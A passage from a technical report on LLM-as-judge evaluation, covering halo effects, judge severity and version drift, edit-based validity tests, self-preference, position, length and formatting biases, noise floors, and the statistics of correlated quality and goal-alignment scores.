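When a judge produces several scores in one call, each later score can depend on the earlier ones, because they are part of the model's input by then. Sunkavalli tested using a separate call for each competency, with six of the cheaper judges scoring 125 ENEM essays. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, with decreases for five of the six judges.

This was an exploratory test on a small sample, and it left out the more expensive models. The Claude Sonnet and Opus judges already had residual halo between 0.15 and 0.22 when they gave all five scores in one call, so scoring each criterion separately may help them less. It is still inexpensive to try, because according to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, separate scoring raises the cost by a much smaller factor than the number of requests.

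Feuer and colleagues seem to doubt the value of separate calls. When their judges scored each criterion in isolation, the scores changed a great deal but the ranking of models did not, so they concluded that scoring everything together had not caused the failures. A stable ranking is weak support for that conclusion, because the same models could actually be best at both correctness and style even if the judge confused the two in many individual responses. Sunkavalli measured this confusion within individual essays, which is closer to what an evaluator needs to know here.

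Separate calls can't completely remove the halo effect, because the judge still reads the same text each time. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-3.5 received only one criterion at a time, and its grammar score still fell when the facts were wrong. Polished prose could similarly make a judge more willing to accept that a response meets a need, even in a call that never mentions quality.

### Strictness can look like a difference between the scores

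Two scores can also differ for reasons unrelated to the response, such as a judge's severity, which is how low or high it scores on average compared with other raters. In Sunkavalli's audit, Llama 3.3 70B scored ENEM essays 30 points above the human reference on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it. That 219-point difference on a 1,000-point scale is equivalent to nearly 0.9 points on a scale from 1 to 5, almost as large as the gap between the online education response's two scores.

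A judge's correlation with human scores doesn't measure its severity. All twelve judges' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.47 to 0.56, so a developer choosing a judge by correlation would see little difference between the most lenient and the strictest. Trained people differed much less in severity. On the English essays, the two human raters' averages differed by no more than about 1% of the score range, while the judges' averages were spread over 15 to 33% of it.

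Using one judge for both scores reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a judge can be strict under one rubric and lenient under another. When Sunkavalli replaced the five ENEM sub-scores with a single overall score, some judges became stricter relative to the human scores and others more lenient, by up to 0.79 of a standard deviation. Prompt length may matter too. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026), ten reasoning models judged whether answers were accurate. More detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and changing the judge shifted it by up to 56.1 points, although overall accuracy rarely changed much.

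A goal-alignment prompt is usually longer than a quality prompt and requires more evidence, so it could produce lower scores even for responses that serve the user well. To tell whether a quality score of 4 and a goal score of 3 indicate a mismatch, the evaluator also needs to know what scores each prompt typically produces.

Changing the judge's version can create a gap as well. As Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, point out, scores can move while the responses stay fixed. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the ENEM essays, and the average score shifted in all five:

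| Change of judge | Shift in average score (points in 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The two Sonnet updates moved scores in opposite directions, so an evaluator can't predict the next shift from the last one. If someone scored quality with Sonnet 4.5 and goal alignment with Sonnet 4.6, a shift of 133 points would put the two scores about half a point apart on a 1-to-5 scale, even if the responses were equally good on both measures.

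The evaluator should therefore use one version of the judge for both scores and rescore a fixed set of outputs whenever the judge changes. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts with a probability of at least 86%, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100. The rescoring should cover both scores, because an update may change one more than the other.

### What a valid judge should ignore and what it should notice

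Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a valid judge's verdict should stay the same after an edit that preserves the property it measures, and change after an edit that alters that property. They call the rates at which a judge does these things invariance and sensitivity, respectively. Most tests of judges check only invariance.

An evaluator needs both the invariance rate and the sensitivity rate, because a useless judge can still get 50% on their average. A judge that gives every response a 4 gets there with perfect invariance and no sensitivity, and one that changes its score after every edit gets there with the reverse.

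Chen and colleagues measured how well judges detect scientific claims that go beyond their evidence. They edited claims to make them either broader or more certain. For example, if a study supports the claim that a method "may improve performance in this basin", changing "this basin" to "all basins" makes the claim broader, and removing "may" makes it more certain. Control edits changed only formatting, word order or formality.

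Three annotators checked 478 pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited. The experiment used only edits that most of them agreed had the intended effect. They also found that some of the padding Chen and colleagues had meant to be harmless, such as "as is well known", added a claim that the evidence didn't establish. Chen and colleagues revised those edits, but the annotators still disagreed about them too often, so the final analysis excluded those edits.

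Seven judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the control edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that altered the claim. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of the altering edits. Verdicts changed more often when an edit made the claim broader (38.3%) than when it made the claim more certain (26.2%). Chen and colleagues had set each judge's threshold for a changed verdict so that it would keep its verdict after at least 90% of control edits. A looser threshold would detect more altered claims, but it would also change more verdicts after edits that the judge should ignore.

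This experiment concerns scientific claims, not users' goals, so the rates may be quite different for a judge with a goal card. But a stable goal score could have the same weakness, because a judge that mostly ignores the card will also give consistent scores.

### A two-way edit test

The same two conditions directly test whether quality and goal alignment are separate. Changing the goal for the same output should change only the goal alignment score, while making the prose rougher under the same goal should mainly change the quality score.

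The response about online education can serve as an example once its two minor faults are removed. Removing them raises its quality score to 5 and leaves its goal score at 3. If the quality score had stayed at 4, adding clumsy sentences might not have lowered it, because the rubric doesn't count how many minor faults a response has.

The evaluator then makes three changes, one at a time:

- **Change the goal.** Keep the text, but replace the school owner's card with one for an investor who is comparing companies that sell tutoring to schools. The investor needs the companies' revenue growth, profit margins and main competitors, and the response contains none of these.
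- **Roughen the prose.** Keep the owner's card and every fact, but add errors, as in "31% of working adult in France says they would took evening language course online".
- **Replace a fact the user needs.** Keep the owner's card and the polished style, but give the three courses' class sizes instead of their prices. The card states that a response without prices is useless.

All the scores below are invented. Judge A scores quality and goal alignment in separate calls, and Judge B scores both in one call that includes the goal card.

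| Version | What should move | Judge A: quality | Judge A: goal | Judge B: quality | Judge B: goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected response, owner's card | Starting point | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Same text, investor's card | Goal alignment | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Rough prose, owner's card | Quality | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Class sizes for prices, owner's card | Goal alignment | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Judge A passes because each change moves only the score it should. Judge B gives 4 and 2 to all three altered versions. It has detected that something is worse, but a developer couldn't tell from its scores whether to fix the writing, add the prices or find out who the user is.

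Changing the card tests only Judge A's goal score. Its quality prompt doesn't include the card, so the quality score would change only by chance. Replacing the prices tests the quality score too, because the quality judge sees the altered text. The new sentence should be as specific and as relevant to the written request as the old one, or the quality score may fall because the text is worse.

One response is enough to illustrate the test but not to judge a judge. A fuller version could work like this:

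1. Choose about 50 outputs with goal cards. Leave out any whose scores are already at the bottom of the scale, since they have no room to fall.
2. Make the three changes to each output, and add a harmless one, such as turning a paragraph into a list when the card leaves the format open.
3. Ask at least two people which scores each change should affect, before anyone sees the judge's scores. Drop the changes on which they disagree.
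4. Score each original twice to see how much the scores vary when nothing changes, then score every altered version with the same judge, prompts and settings.
5. For each score, report how often it moved in the right direction when it should have, and how often it stayed still when it should have.

With 50 outputs, a true rate of 90% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Chen and colleagues' minimum of 90% for invariance is a reasonable starting point, but it isn't necessarily right for every use. The evaluator should also check how far the scores move. If the goal score falls by one point after half of the prose edits, the problem is more serious when the goal scores of the models under test also differ by about one point.

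If the goal score falls when only the prose gets worse, the evaluator can switch to separate calls and required quotations, as in the two judge prompts given earlier. Adding "ignore the writing style" to the prompt is less promising, because such instructions helped Hu and colleagues little. If the goal score barely moves when the card changes, the judge isn't using the card enough, and separate calls won't fix that. Stating the needs more explicitly or using a different judge may work better. The evaluator has to rerun the test after any of these changes.

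### When both scores should move

The two scores should not be completely independent. If the prose is so garbled that nobody can find the prices or the survey figures, the response is incoherent and its quality score should be 1. Its goal score should also be 1, because it meets none of the owner's needs. A judge that gave it a 3 for goal alignment would be reconstructing facts that the owner could not have found.

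The difficult cases are texts with more than a few clumsy sentences that are still readable. One way to settle these cases is to give the roughened text to someone like the intended reader and ask for the three prices. The goal score should stay the same if that person finds them quickly, and fall along with the quality score if not.

For some requests, good writing is part of the goal. Someone applying for a job as a copywriter needs a cover letter that shows they write well, so roughening its prose should lower both scores. In that case, the goal card should list polished writing as a need, because the goal judge is otherwise instructed to ignore style. Chen and colleagues likewise note that one of their own edits, a change in formality, is harmless when the judge is assessing whether a claim fits its evidence, but not when it is assessing tone.

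Factual errors should usually lower both scores as well. A false price is a serious fault under the quality rubric because it would mislead any reader, and it lowers goal alignment because the school owner needs the real price to make the decision. But a judge without access to the real prices may miss the error in both calls, in which case the two scores would agree and both would be too high.

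## Checking for judge biases that move one score more than the other

The edit test shows whether each score responds to the right changes in a text. It can't detect a bias that depends on which model wrote the text or where the text appears in the prompt, and it can detect a length or formatting bias only if the evaluator edits those features.

These biases matter most when they affect one score more than the other, because they then change the gap between the scores (overall quality minus goal alignment). A bias that raises both scores by 0.5 makes the output look better but doesn't change the gap. If it raises quality by 0.5 and goal alignment by 0.1, the gap grows by 0.4, and the output seems to miss its purpose by more than it does. None of the studies below scored outputs against a goal card, so any conclusion about the gap drawn from them is an inference that evaluators need to check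 on their own judge.

### Favouring the judge's own outputs

A judge may overrate text from its own model, but as with DeepSeek in Peng's Chinese study, high scores alone don't prove it. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, get around this by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising US doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who wrote them. For each answer:

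self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from its own model

Rank 1 is best, so a positive result means the model ranked its own answer closer to the top than the other models did. The average was 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A little of this difference arises because the other judges push everyone else's answers down when they promote their own. If all eight judges promote their own answers equally, an average of 1.22 means each does so by about 1.07 places.

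Hiding the authors' names did not reduce self-preference on the 200 questions where this was tested. It was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. When the rubric was removed on a sample of 100 questions, self-preference was still 1.26 places. The judges must therefore be responding to something in the text, perhaps its style or the kind of evidence it uses. Some of the self-preference could be a defensible difference of opinion about what makes a good answer. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their comparison with doctors' rankings, so they can't say which judges were closer to expert opinion.

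Yes-or-no criteria don't eliminate self-preference either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured how often judges passed outputs that had objectively failed. On coding problems, GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failed outputs at about 20 times the rate it passed those of unrelated models. On simple instructions such as "no commas", most judges favoured their own outputs only slightly, and the effect was statistically clear for only two of the twelve judges.

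Pombal and colleagues found that, on medical conversations, self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication than for those about accuracy, and relatively weak for instruction-following. This suggests that self-preference would inflate a broad quality score more than a goal checklist, which would widen the gap for the judge's own model. But they also found more self-preference on criteria that describe a fault. The goal prompt has two of these, "Would make it useless" and "Must leave alone", and a judge that overlooks a fault there could raise the goal score by several points.

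The check is to have judges from other companies score the same outputs with both prompts. Ideally, their own models aren't in the comparison. A simple difference between judges isn't enough, because it also includes severity. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. The evaluator should therefore subtract the difference that the same judges show on other models' outputs, as in this invented example:

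| Score | Judge minus outside judges, own model's outputs | Judge minus outside judges, other models' outputs | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | +0.5 | +0.1 | 0.4 |
| Goal alignment | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Here self-preference adds 0.3 to the gap for the judge's own model.

### Order of presentation

When a judge compares two answers, it may favour one because of its position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in about 541,000 judgments. They had every pair judged in both orders and measured position bias as the distance between the first answer's win rate and 50%. On MT-Bench, the bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Leaving ties aside, 0.192 means one position won about 69% of the time.

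Qwen 3 8B was also extremely repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992 when it judged the same pairs again. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, so running the same prompt several times can't reveal position bias.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, probably because the test used pairs of identical answers, where a judge can easily declare a tie. Real outputs differ, so the evaluator should test the judge on those.

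Order effects can occur even when a judge scores one output at a time. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, asked six open-weight judges for several scores in one prompt and varied the order of the criteria. Moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.80 points on a five-point scale, although typical changes were between 0.2 and 0.5. If a judge scores quality and goal alignment in the same prompt, the gap between the two scores could therefore depend on which one the prompt lists first.

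Separate calls remove that problem, but the order of the score levels can still bias the judge. Gemma-3-27B chose whichever level came last in 31.4% of its ratings of summaries. Xu and colleagues put each level in each position equally often, so an unbiased judge would have chosen the last one 20% of the time. Telling judges to ignore the order made almost no difference, but adding two worked examples reduced the bias by about a third.

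To check single scores, the evaluator can shuffle the score levels in the quality prompt and the needs in the goal prompt, then see whether the gap between the two scores changes. Three random orders may be enough for routine use. In Xu and colleagues' tests, among the judges that benefited from shuffling, three orders improved agreement with people about two-thirds as much as ten did.

For pairs, the evaluator should run both orders and average the win rates. A common alternative is to declare a tie whenever the two verdicts differ, but this can discard correct verdicts. In Soumik's tests on tricky pairs that each had a clearly better answer, that rule cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%.

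### Length

Longer answers often contain more useful material, so a judge may treat length itself as a sign of quality. Evidence on how much this matters is hard to reconcile. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict and found a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They contrast this with reports from 2023 in which such effects accounted for 20 to 40% of the variance, and suggest that newer models are much less sensitive to length. Work such as *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) had also warned about judges rewarding presentation.

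Newer models can't be the whole explanation, because Soumik found large effects in some of the same models. Soumik's test expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length without adding facts, then subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter version from the share for the longer one:

| Judge | Soumik: preference for the padded answer | Norman and colleagues: correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
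| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

Soumik's two answers were alike in almost everything except length, so even a slight preference could decide the verdict. Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs that differed in many other ways, with one prompt template and the models' reasoning switched off. They warn against assuming that their result holds for other rubrics.

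Their correlations are also suspiciously small. Good answers are often longer, so even an unbiased judge should show some correlation with length. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce correlations of 0.01 to 0.02. The results from the two presentation orders may have cancelled each other out in the calculation, and computing the correlation for each order separately would settle this. For now, the study is weak evidence that length has stopped mattering.

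Other studies measured length effects on scores for single outputs. In Ansari and colleagues' data, doubling an answer's length was associated with a 0.59-point increase on a 0-to-5 scale, though longer answers may also have been better. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found correlations of 0.21 to 0.25 between length and score on three public benchmarks, but almost no correlation on tasks with explicit length and format requirements. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) found that padding had little effect under a detailed rubric. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) reports that a model giving one holistic score was less sensitive to length than human raters were.

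Padding seems more likely to raise the quality score than the goal alignment score. The quality prompt rewards depth, while the goal prompt requires a quotation for each need, which filler doesn't supply. Padded outputs would then appear to miss the user's purpose when their real fault is wordiness. However, extra length can legitimately raise the goal score if it includes something the user needs.

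The check must therefore add words without adding facts. The evaluator can pad a sample of outputs to about twice their length and rescore them, and neither score should rise. The edit test already covers outputs that lose something the user needs. Current judges will probably notice such a loss, since all five that Soumik tested preferred complete answers to truncated ones in at least 88% of pairs.

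### Formatting and style

Soumik also compared markdown answers, which use headings and bullet points, with plain-prose versions of the same content. The score, again the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every LLM judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73 to 97% of those pairs.

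The human sample is small, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most of these judges overvalue formatting. Reasoning step by step before the verdict reduced the preference to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude but did not remove it. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) applies this kind of test to research proposals by changing how a text presents a scientific idea while keeping the idea the same.

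Pairwise verdicts don't measure the size of a difference, so we can't work out from a preference of 0.76 how many points formatting adds. To find the effect on the gap, the evaluator has to score the two versions separately.

I would expect quality to move more, because its prompt asks about organisation, and the goal prompt tells the judge to ignore style.

Some of that movement is fair, since headings can make a long report easier to use. But if one model formats heavily and another doesn't, the first can get a higher quality score for equally useful content. The larger gap between its quality and goal alignment scores will then look like a failure to serve the user.

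Converting both models' outputs to plain text and rescoring them tests for formatting bias. If the difference between the models' score gaps disappears, formatting produced it. The test should exclude outputs whose goal card asks for a particular format.

### Why more judges may not repair a goal score

Averaging several judges cancels errors that differ from judge to judge, but keeps the errors they share:

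error variance of the average = shared part + individual part ÷ number of judges

If the error variance has a shared part of 0.2 and an individual part of 0.3, one judge has a total error variance of 0.50 and the average of five judges has 0.26. Adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.20. Self-preference is partly an individual error. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of judges from five model families reduced it but did not eliminate it.

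Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, looked for shared errors. Their study covers 42 judges, but the main comparison with people uses five judges and three human raters, who scored 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Rubric | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Last figure as a share of human agreement |
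|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

The study classes the first two rubrics as subjective. On these, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. Agreement among judges is therefore poor evidence that they are right. The judges did better on task quality, where a rater could verify the requirements.

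Averaging several judges' scores raised their correlation with human scores, but only up to a point. On linguistic acceptability, one judge's correlation with the average of two people was about 0.25, and the average of five judges reached about 0.38. Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate that an unlimited number of similar judges would reach about 0.40, below the 0.43 reached by one additional person. On hallucinations, the extrapolated correlation was only very slightly below one person's, and on task quality, two judges together did better than one person.

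A panel may work well for a goal checklist based on a confirmed card, because the checklist resembles the task-quality rubric. This is tentative, since the study had only one verifiable rubric. But a panel can't correct a goal that every judge infers wrongly, or a card that omits an essential need, because adding judges doesn't supply the missing information.

Disagreement between judges is also an unreliable guide to which outputs people should review. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 small open-weight judges with human raters on 1,600 summaries. It measured how far ratings strayed from those predicted by each summary's quality and each rater's strictness. Where the judges' ratings strayed was almost unrelated to where people's did, with a rank correlation of 0.089. Human review should therefore include some randomly chosen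 outputs as well as those on which the judges disagree.

### Noise floors

Even without a consistent bias towards length or formatting, a small difference between two average scores may not survive a change of judge. Anand estimated the smallest difference that an evaluation can reliably detect, using 42 combinations of model and prompt, nine judges and four sets of tasks. The calculation for a comparison between two systems is:

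noise variance = A ÷ tasks + B ÷ judges + C ÷ (tasks × judges) + D ÷ (tasks × judges × runs)

noise floor = 1.96 × √(2 × noise variance)

A reflects systems doing better on some tasks than others, and B reflects judges favouring different systems overall. C covers judges' reactions to particular systems on particular tasks, and D covers random variation between runs.

More test items don't solve the problem because they don't reduce B. Suppose a judge adds 0.3 points on every task for one model's manner. Running a thousand tasks would let us measure that 0.3 very precisely, but wouldn't remove it. On MT-Bench questions with one judge, the floor was 0.63 points on a 0-to-5 scale with 30 tasks and 0.54 with 80. Anand's variance estimates imply that it would still be about 0.47 with unlimited tasks.

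Across the four sets, the floors ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points at the usual number of tasks. But they depend on the judges, and Anand's nine judges included an old model and a deliberately weak one. With only the six current models as judges, and assuming the systems differed as much as before, MT-Bench's floor with unlimited tasks would fall from about 0.47 to 0.29.

Peng's overall Chinese result for goal alignment is a difference of 0.262 on a 1-to-5 scale, equivalent to 0.33 on a 0-to-5 scale, which is below all four floors. That doesn't necessarily make it noise, because Anand didn't test goal alignment, and a detailed goal card might leave less room for judges' individual tastes. B also doesn't affect a claim that is only about how DeepSeek scored those outputs. But anyone claiming that specified prompts serve users' goals better in general should first check whether other judges find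 the same difference.

Comparing two systems' gaps is harder still because both scores add noise. If the two scores have equal and independent noise, the floor for the gap is √2 times as high, so 0.41 becomes 0.58. If a judge's biases affect both scores alike, they partly cancel and the floor is lower. The evaluator should calculate the gap separately for each judge and check how much it varies between them.

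For a fixed number of judgments, it is often better to use more judges and fewer tasks. With 120 judgments per system on MT-Bench, Anand's best design was 30 tasks with four judges, each scoring once. Pairwise comparison is another option, since judges disagreed far less about which of two answers was better. However, systems in that test won 8.6 percentage points more often when they came first, and Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was worse in pairwise comparisons.

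Lower noise doesn't guarantee a more accurate score. On a set of human-rated summaries, going from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised Anand's reliability measure from 0.711 to 0.959, but rank agreement with experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

### An order of checks

The evaluator can run these checks on about 50 outputs per model, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources. In these checks, "difference" means one model's or prompt's average gap minus another's.

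| Step | Check | Don't trust the gap if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score the same outputs twice with nothing changed | The difference changes by about as much as its own size |
| 2 | Shuffle the score levels and the needs, or swap the answers in each pair | The difference disappears or reverses |
| 3 | Convert all outputs to plain text, unless the card specifies a format | The difference disappears or reverses |
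| 4 | Pad the outputs without adding facts | One score rises by more than it varied in step 1 |
| 5 | Rescore with judges from companies whose models aren't in the comparison | The difference appears only with the original judge |
| 6 | Calculate the noise floor for the gap from at least four judges | The difference is smaller than the floor |
| 7 | Have people who know the goal score a random sample | The judges agree with each other but not with those people |

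## Reading the two scores together

Once the gap between the scores has passed these checks, the evaluator has to decide what to do about it. The goal score can be worth keeping even when it correlates highly with overall quality. Two scores that correlate at 0.8 still rank about one pair of outputs in five in opposite orders, so a developer choosing between two drafts could easily pick a different one depending on the score.

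### How often correlated scores disagree

If the two scores are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of them), the share of pairs that they rank in opposite orders depends only on their correlation, r:

share in opposite orders = arccos(r) ÷ π

Here arccos(r) is the angle whose cosine is r, measured in radians. With the angle in degrees, divide by 180 instead of π.

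| Correlation | Angle | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 33% |
| 0.7 | 46° | 25% |
| 0.8 | 37° | 20% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 14% |
| 0.99 | 8° | 5% |

Hansen and Luo (2023), in *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation*, a paper about stock prices, prove an equivalent result and trace it back to 1899. For two outputs, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Subtract one output's scores from the other's, which gives a difference in quality and a difference in goal alignment. These differences correlate at r, just as the scores do, because subtracting doubles the variation in each score and the variation they share.
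2. Rescale both differences to a spread of 1. Call the quality difference x. The goal difference is then r × x + √(1 − r²) × y, where y is the part that quality can't predict.
3. Plot x across the page and y up it. Since x and y are independent and have the same bell-curve spread, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre.
4. The quality difference changes sign at one line through the centre and the goal difference at another. The angle between these lines is the one whose cosine is r.
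5. The scores disagree when the point falls in either of the two opposite wedges between the lines. At r = 0.5 each wedge is 60° wide, so together they cover 120° of the 360°, or a third.

The two scores disagree mostly on pairs of outputs that are similar in quality. At r = 0.8, they disagree on about 17% of pairs whose quality differs by one standard deviation, and on only 3% of pairs two standard deviations apart. At r = 0.5, those figures are 34% and 21%, so even an output of clearly higher quality has about a one-in-five chance of serving the goal less well.

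Real scores aren't exactly normally distributed. Hansen and Luo found that the formula was a good approximation for two other distributions, but they note that it can fail badly for some. Whole-number scores also produce ties, which the formula doesn't account for. An evaluator who has both sets of scores can count the disagreements directly.

The correlation should be measured on outputs that someone would actually choose between. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful responses to a test set, the correlation between a judge's scores and the reference labels rose from 0.47 to 0.82, even though the judge was no better at telling the good responses apart. According to the formula, two sets of scores put 19% of pairs in opposite orders when their correlation is 0.82, but 41% when it is 0.27, the judge's correlation within a single prompt. Quality and goal alignment could show the same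 pattern, since a very poor output will score badly on both.

### Choosing the best of ten

Developers often have a model write several outputs and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-N selection. With ten outputs and normally distributed scores, the highest quality score is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected goal score of that output is r × 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, where r is the correlation between the two scores, because the part of the goal score that quality doesn't predict averages out to zero. At r = 0.5, this is 0.77 standard deviations, which is 0.77 lower than if the developer had chosen by the goal score.

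The loss grows with the number of outputs:

| Outputs to choose from | Expected goal score, chosen by goal | Expected goal score, chosen by quality (r = 0.5) | Loss at r = 0.5 | Loss at r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.50 |

Generating more outputs raises the best available goal score, but a developer who selects on quality gets only the fraction r of that improvement. In this model the chosen output's goal score still rises on average, so generating more outputs does no harm. In practice it could do harm if the highest quality scores go to unusually long or polished outputs, because the quality score may then no longer predict the goal score among the top outputs.

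Selecting the best of ten responses by quality also creates a gap between the two scores. If the scores correlate at r = 0.5, the winner averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on quality but only 0.77 on goal alignment, and about one winner in five is below the mean on goal alignment. An evaluator who looks only at winners could wrongly conclude that the model sacrifices goal alignment for quality.

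Landesberg derives the same rule for judges and reference labels. In the normal model, a judge captures a share of the possible improvement over a random choice equal to its correlation with the labels within a prompt. In a test of five judges on 500 prompts with four responses each, the correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.70. The judges captured between 18.6% and 69.4% of the improvement, each within six percentage points of the prediction.

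On the main set of 5,000 prompts, GPT-5 captured 21.0%, below the 27% expected from its within-prompt correlation of 0.27. It picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with roughly 25% for a random choice. Landesberg attributes the shortfall partly to ties. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two responses shared the top score on 99% of the prompts.

A five-point scale makes this worse. In Landesberg's calculations for a judge with a fixed amount of noise, continuous scores captured 57.6% of the improvement, 20 score levels 54.9%, and five levels 40.8%. A 1-to-5 quality or goal score is therefore poorly suited to picking one output from many unless something else breaks the ties.

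Repeated scoring can break some ties. In the 500-prompt sample, averaging five scores per response cut ties at the top from 99% to 29% and raised accuracy from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two candidates when they were close gave 51.0% accuracy, with 7.7 judgments per prompt instead of 20. Direct comparison works well on single pairs but is less dependable here. When GPT-5 compared all four responses with one another on 40 prompts, it captured 68.6% of the improvement, compared with 79.8% for scoring them separately.

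All of these formulas give averages. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates the worst case, the largest loss that scores with a given correlation could cause when used to choose a candidate for each task. With ten candidates, scores with a correlation of up to about 0.853 can still lead someone to choose a complete failure over a perfect candidate on every task. With fifteen candidates, this can happen even at a correlation of 0.9. The correlation depends on every candidate, but the loss depends only on the best one and the one chosen, which are a small part of the data when there are many candidates.

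Typical losses are much smaller than the worst case, which isn't a forecast. But Viola also gives an example with ordinary numbers, in which two sets of scores both correlate at about 0.954 with the real outcomes. Choosing by one set loses 0.067 per task on a scale from 0 to 1, while choosing by the other loses 0.200.

### Correcting the correlation for noise

Some of the disagreement between quality and goal alignment is just noise. If a judge gives an output a 4 on one run and a 3 on the next, its rank changes although the text hasn't. Noise of this kind usually makes the observed correlation lower than the correlation between the underlying properties, and a standard formula corrects for it:

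corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of quality × reliability of goal alignment)

Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that reflects lasting differences between outputs. Independent noise adds variation to each score but doesn't make the two scores move together, so it reduces their correlation to the true value multiplied by the square root of each reliability. Dividing the observed correlation by both square roots corrects for this. With an observed correlation of 0.70 and reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.85, the corrected correlation is 0.70 ÷ √(0.80 × 0.85), or about 0.85.

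At the observed correlation of 0.70, the two scores put 25% of pairs in opposite orders. At 0.85, the correlation after correcting for judge noise, they would still do so for about 18%. Most of the disagreement would therefore remain if the judge had no noise, which suggests that quality and goal alignment are different properties here. The corrected correlation is the right one for deciding whether the properties differ, but the observed one is right for predicting how often two developers would make different choices, because they will be using the noisy scores.

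The corrected correlation is less certain than it looks. With 100 outputs, an observed correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval of about 0.58 to 0.79. Correction changes that interval to 0.71 to 0.96 if we know both reliabilities exactly, but we usually have to estimate them, which adds more uncertainty.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a reliability coefficient can easily reflect something other than the judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged short science answers against ten-item checklists. Zhu had constructed the answers, so the correct verdicts were certain, and the judge got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong. Zhu then calculated KR-20, a statistic from educational testing that measures how consistently the items on a test rank the people who take it. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones.

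A perfect judge would therefore have seemed only about half reliable, because KR-20 mostly reflected the checklist and the answers. Goal cards are likely to have the same problem. On the language school's card, an output can include the competitors' prices and leave out the number of students needed, so the needs won't be very consistent with each other however good the judge is. Using 0.52 instead of 0.85 in the formula gives a corrected correlation of 1.09, which is impossible.

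Reliability also depends on how much the outputs differ. In Zhu's simulations, a judge with the same 4.72% error rate had a KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied. The choice of judges matters too, as it did for Anand's noise floors. The reliabilities in the formula should therefore come from the same outputs and judges as the correlation, not from another study.

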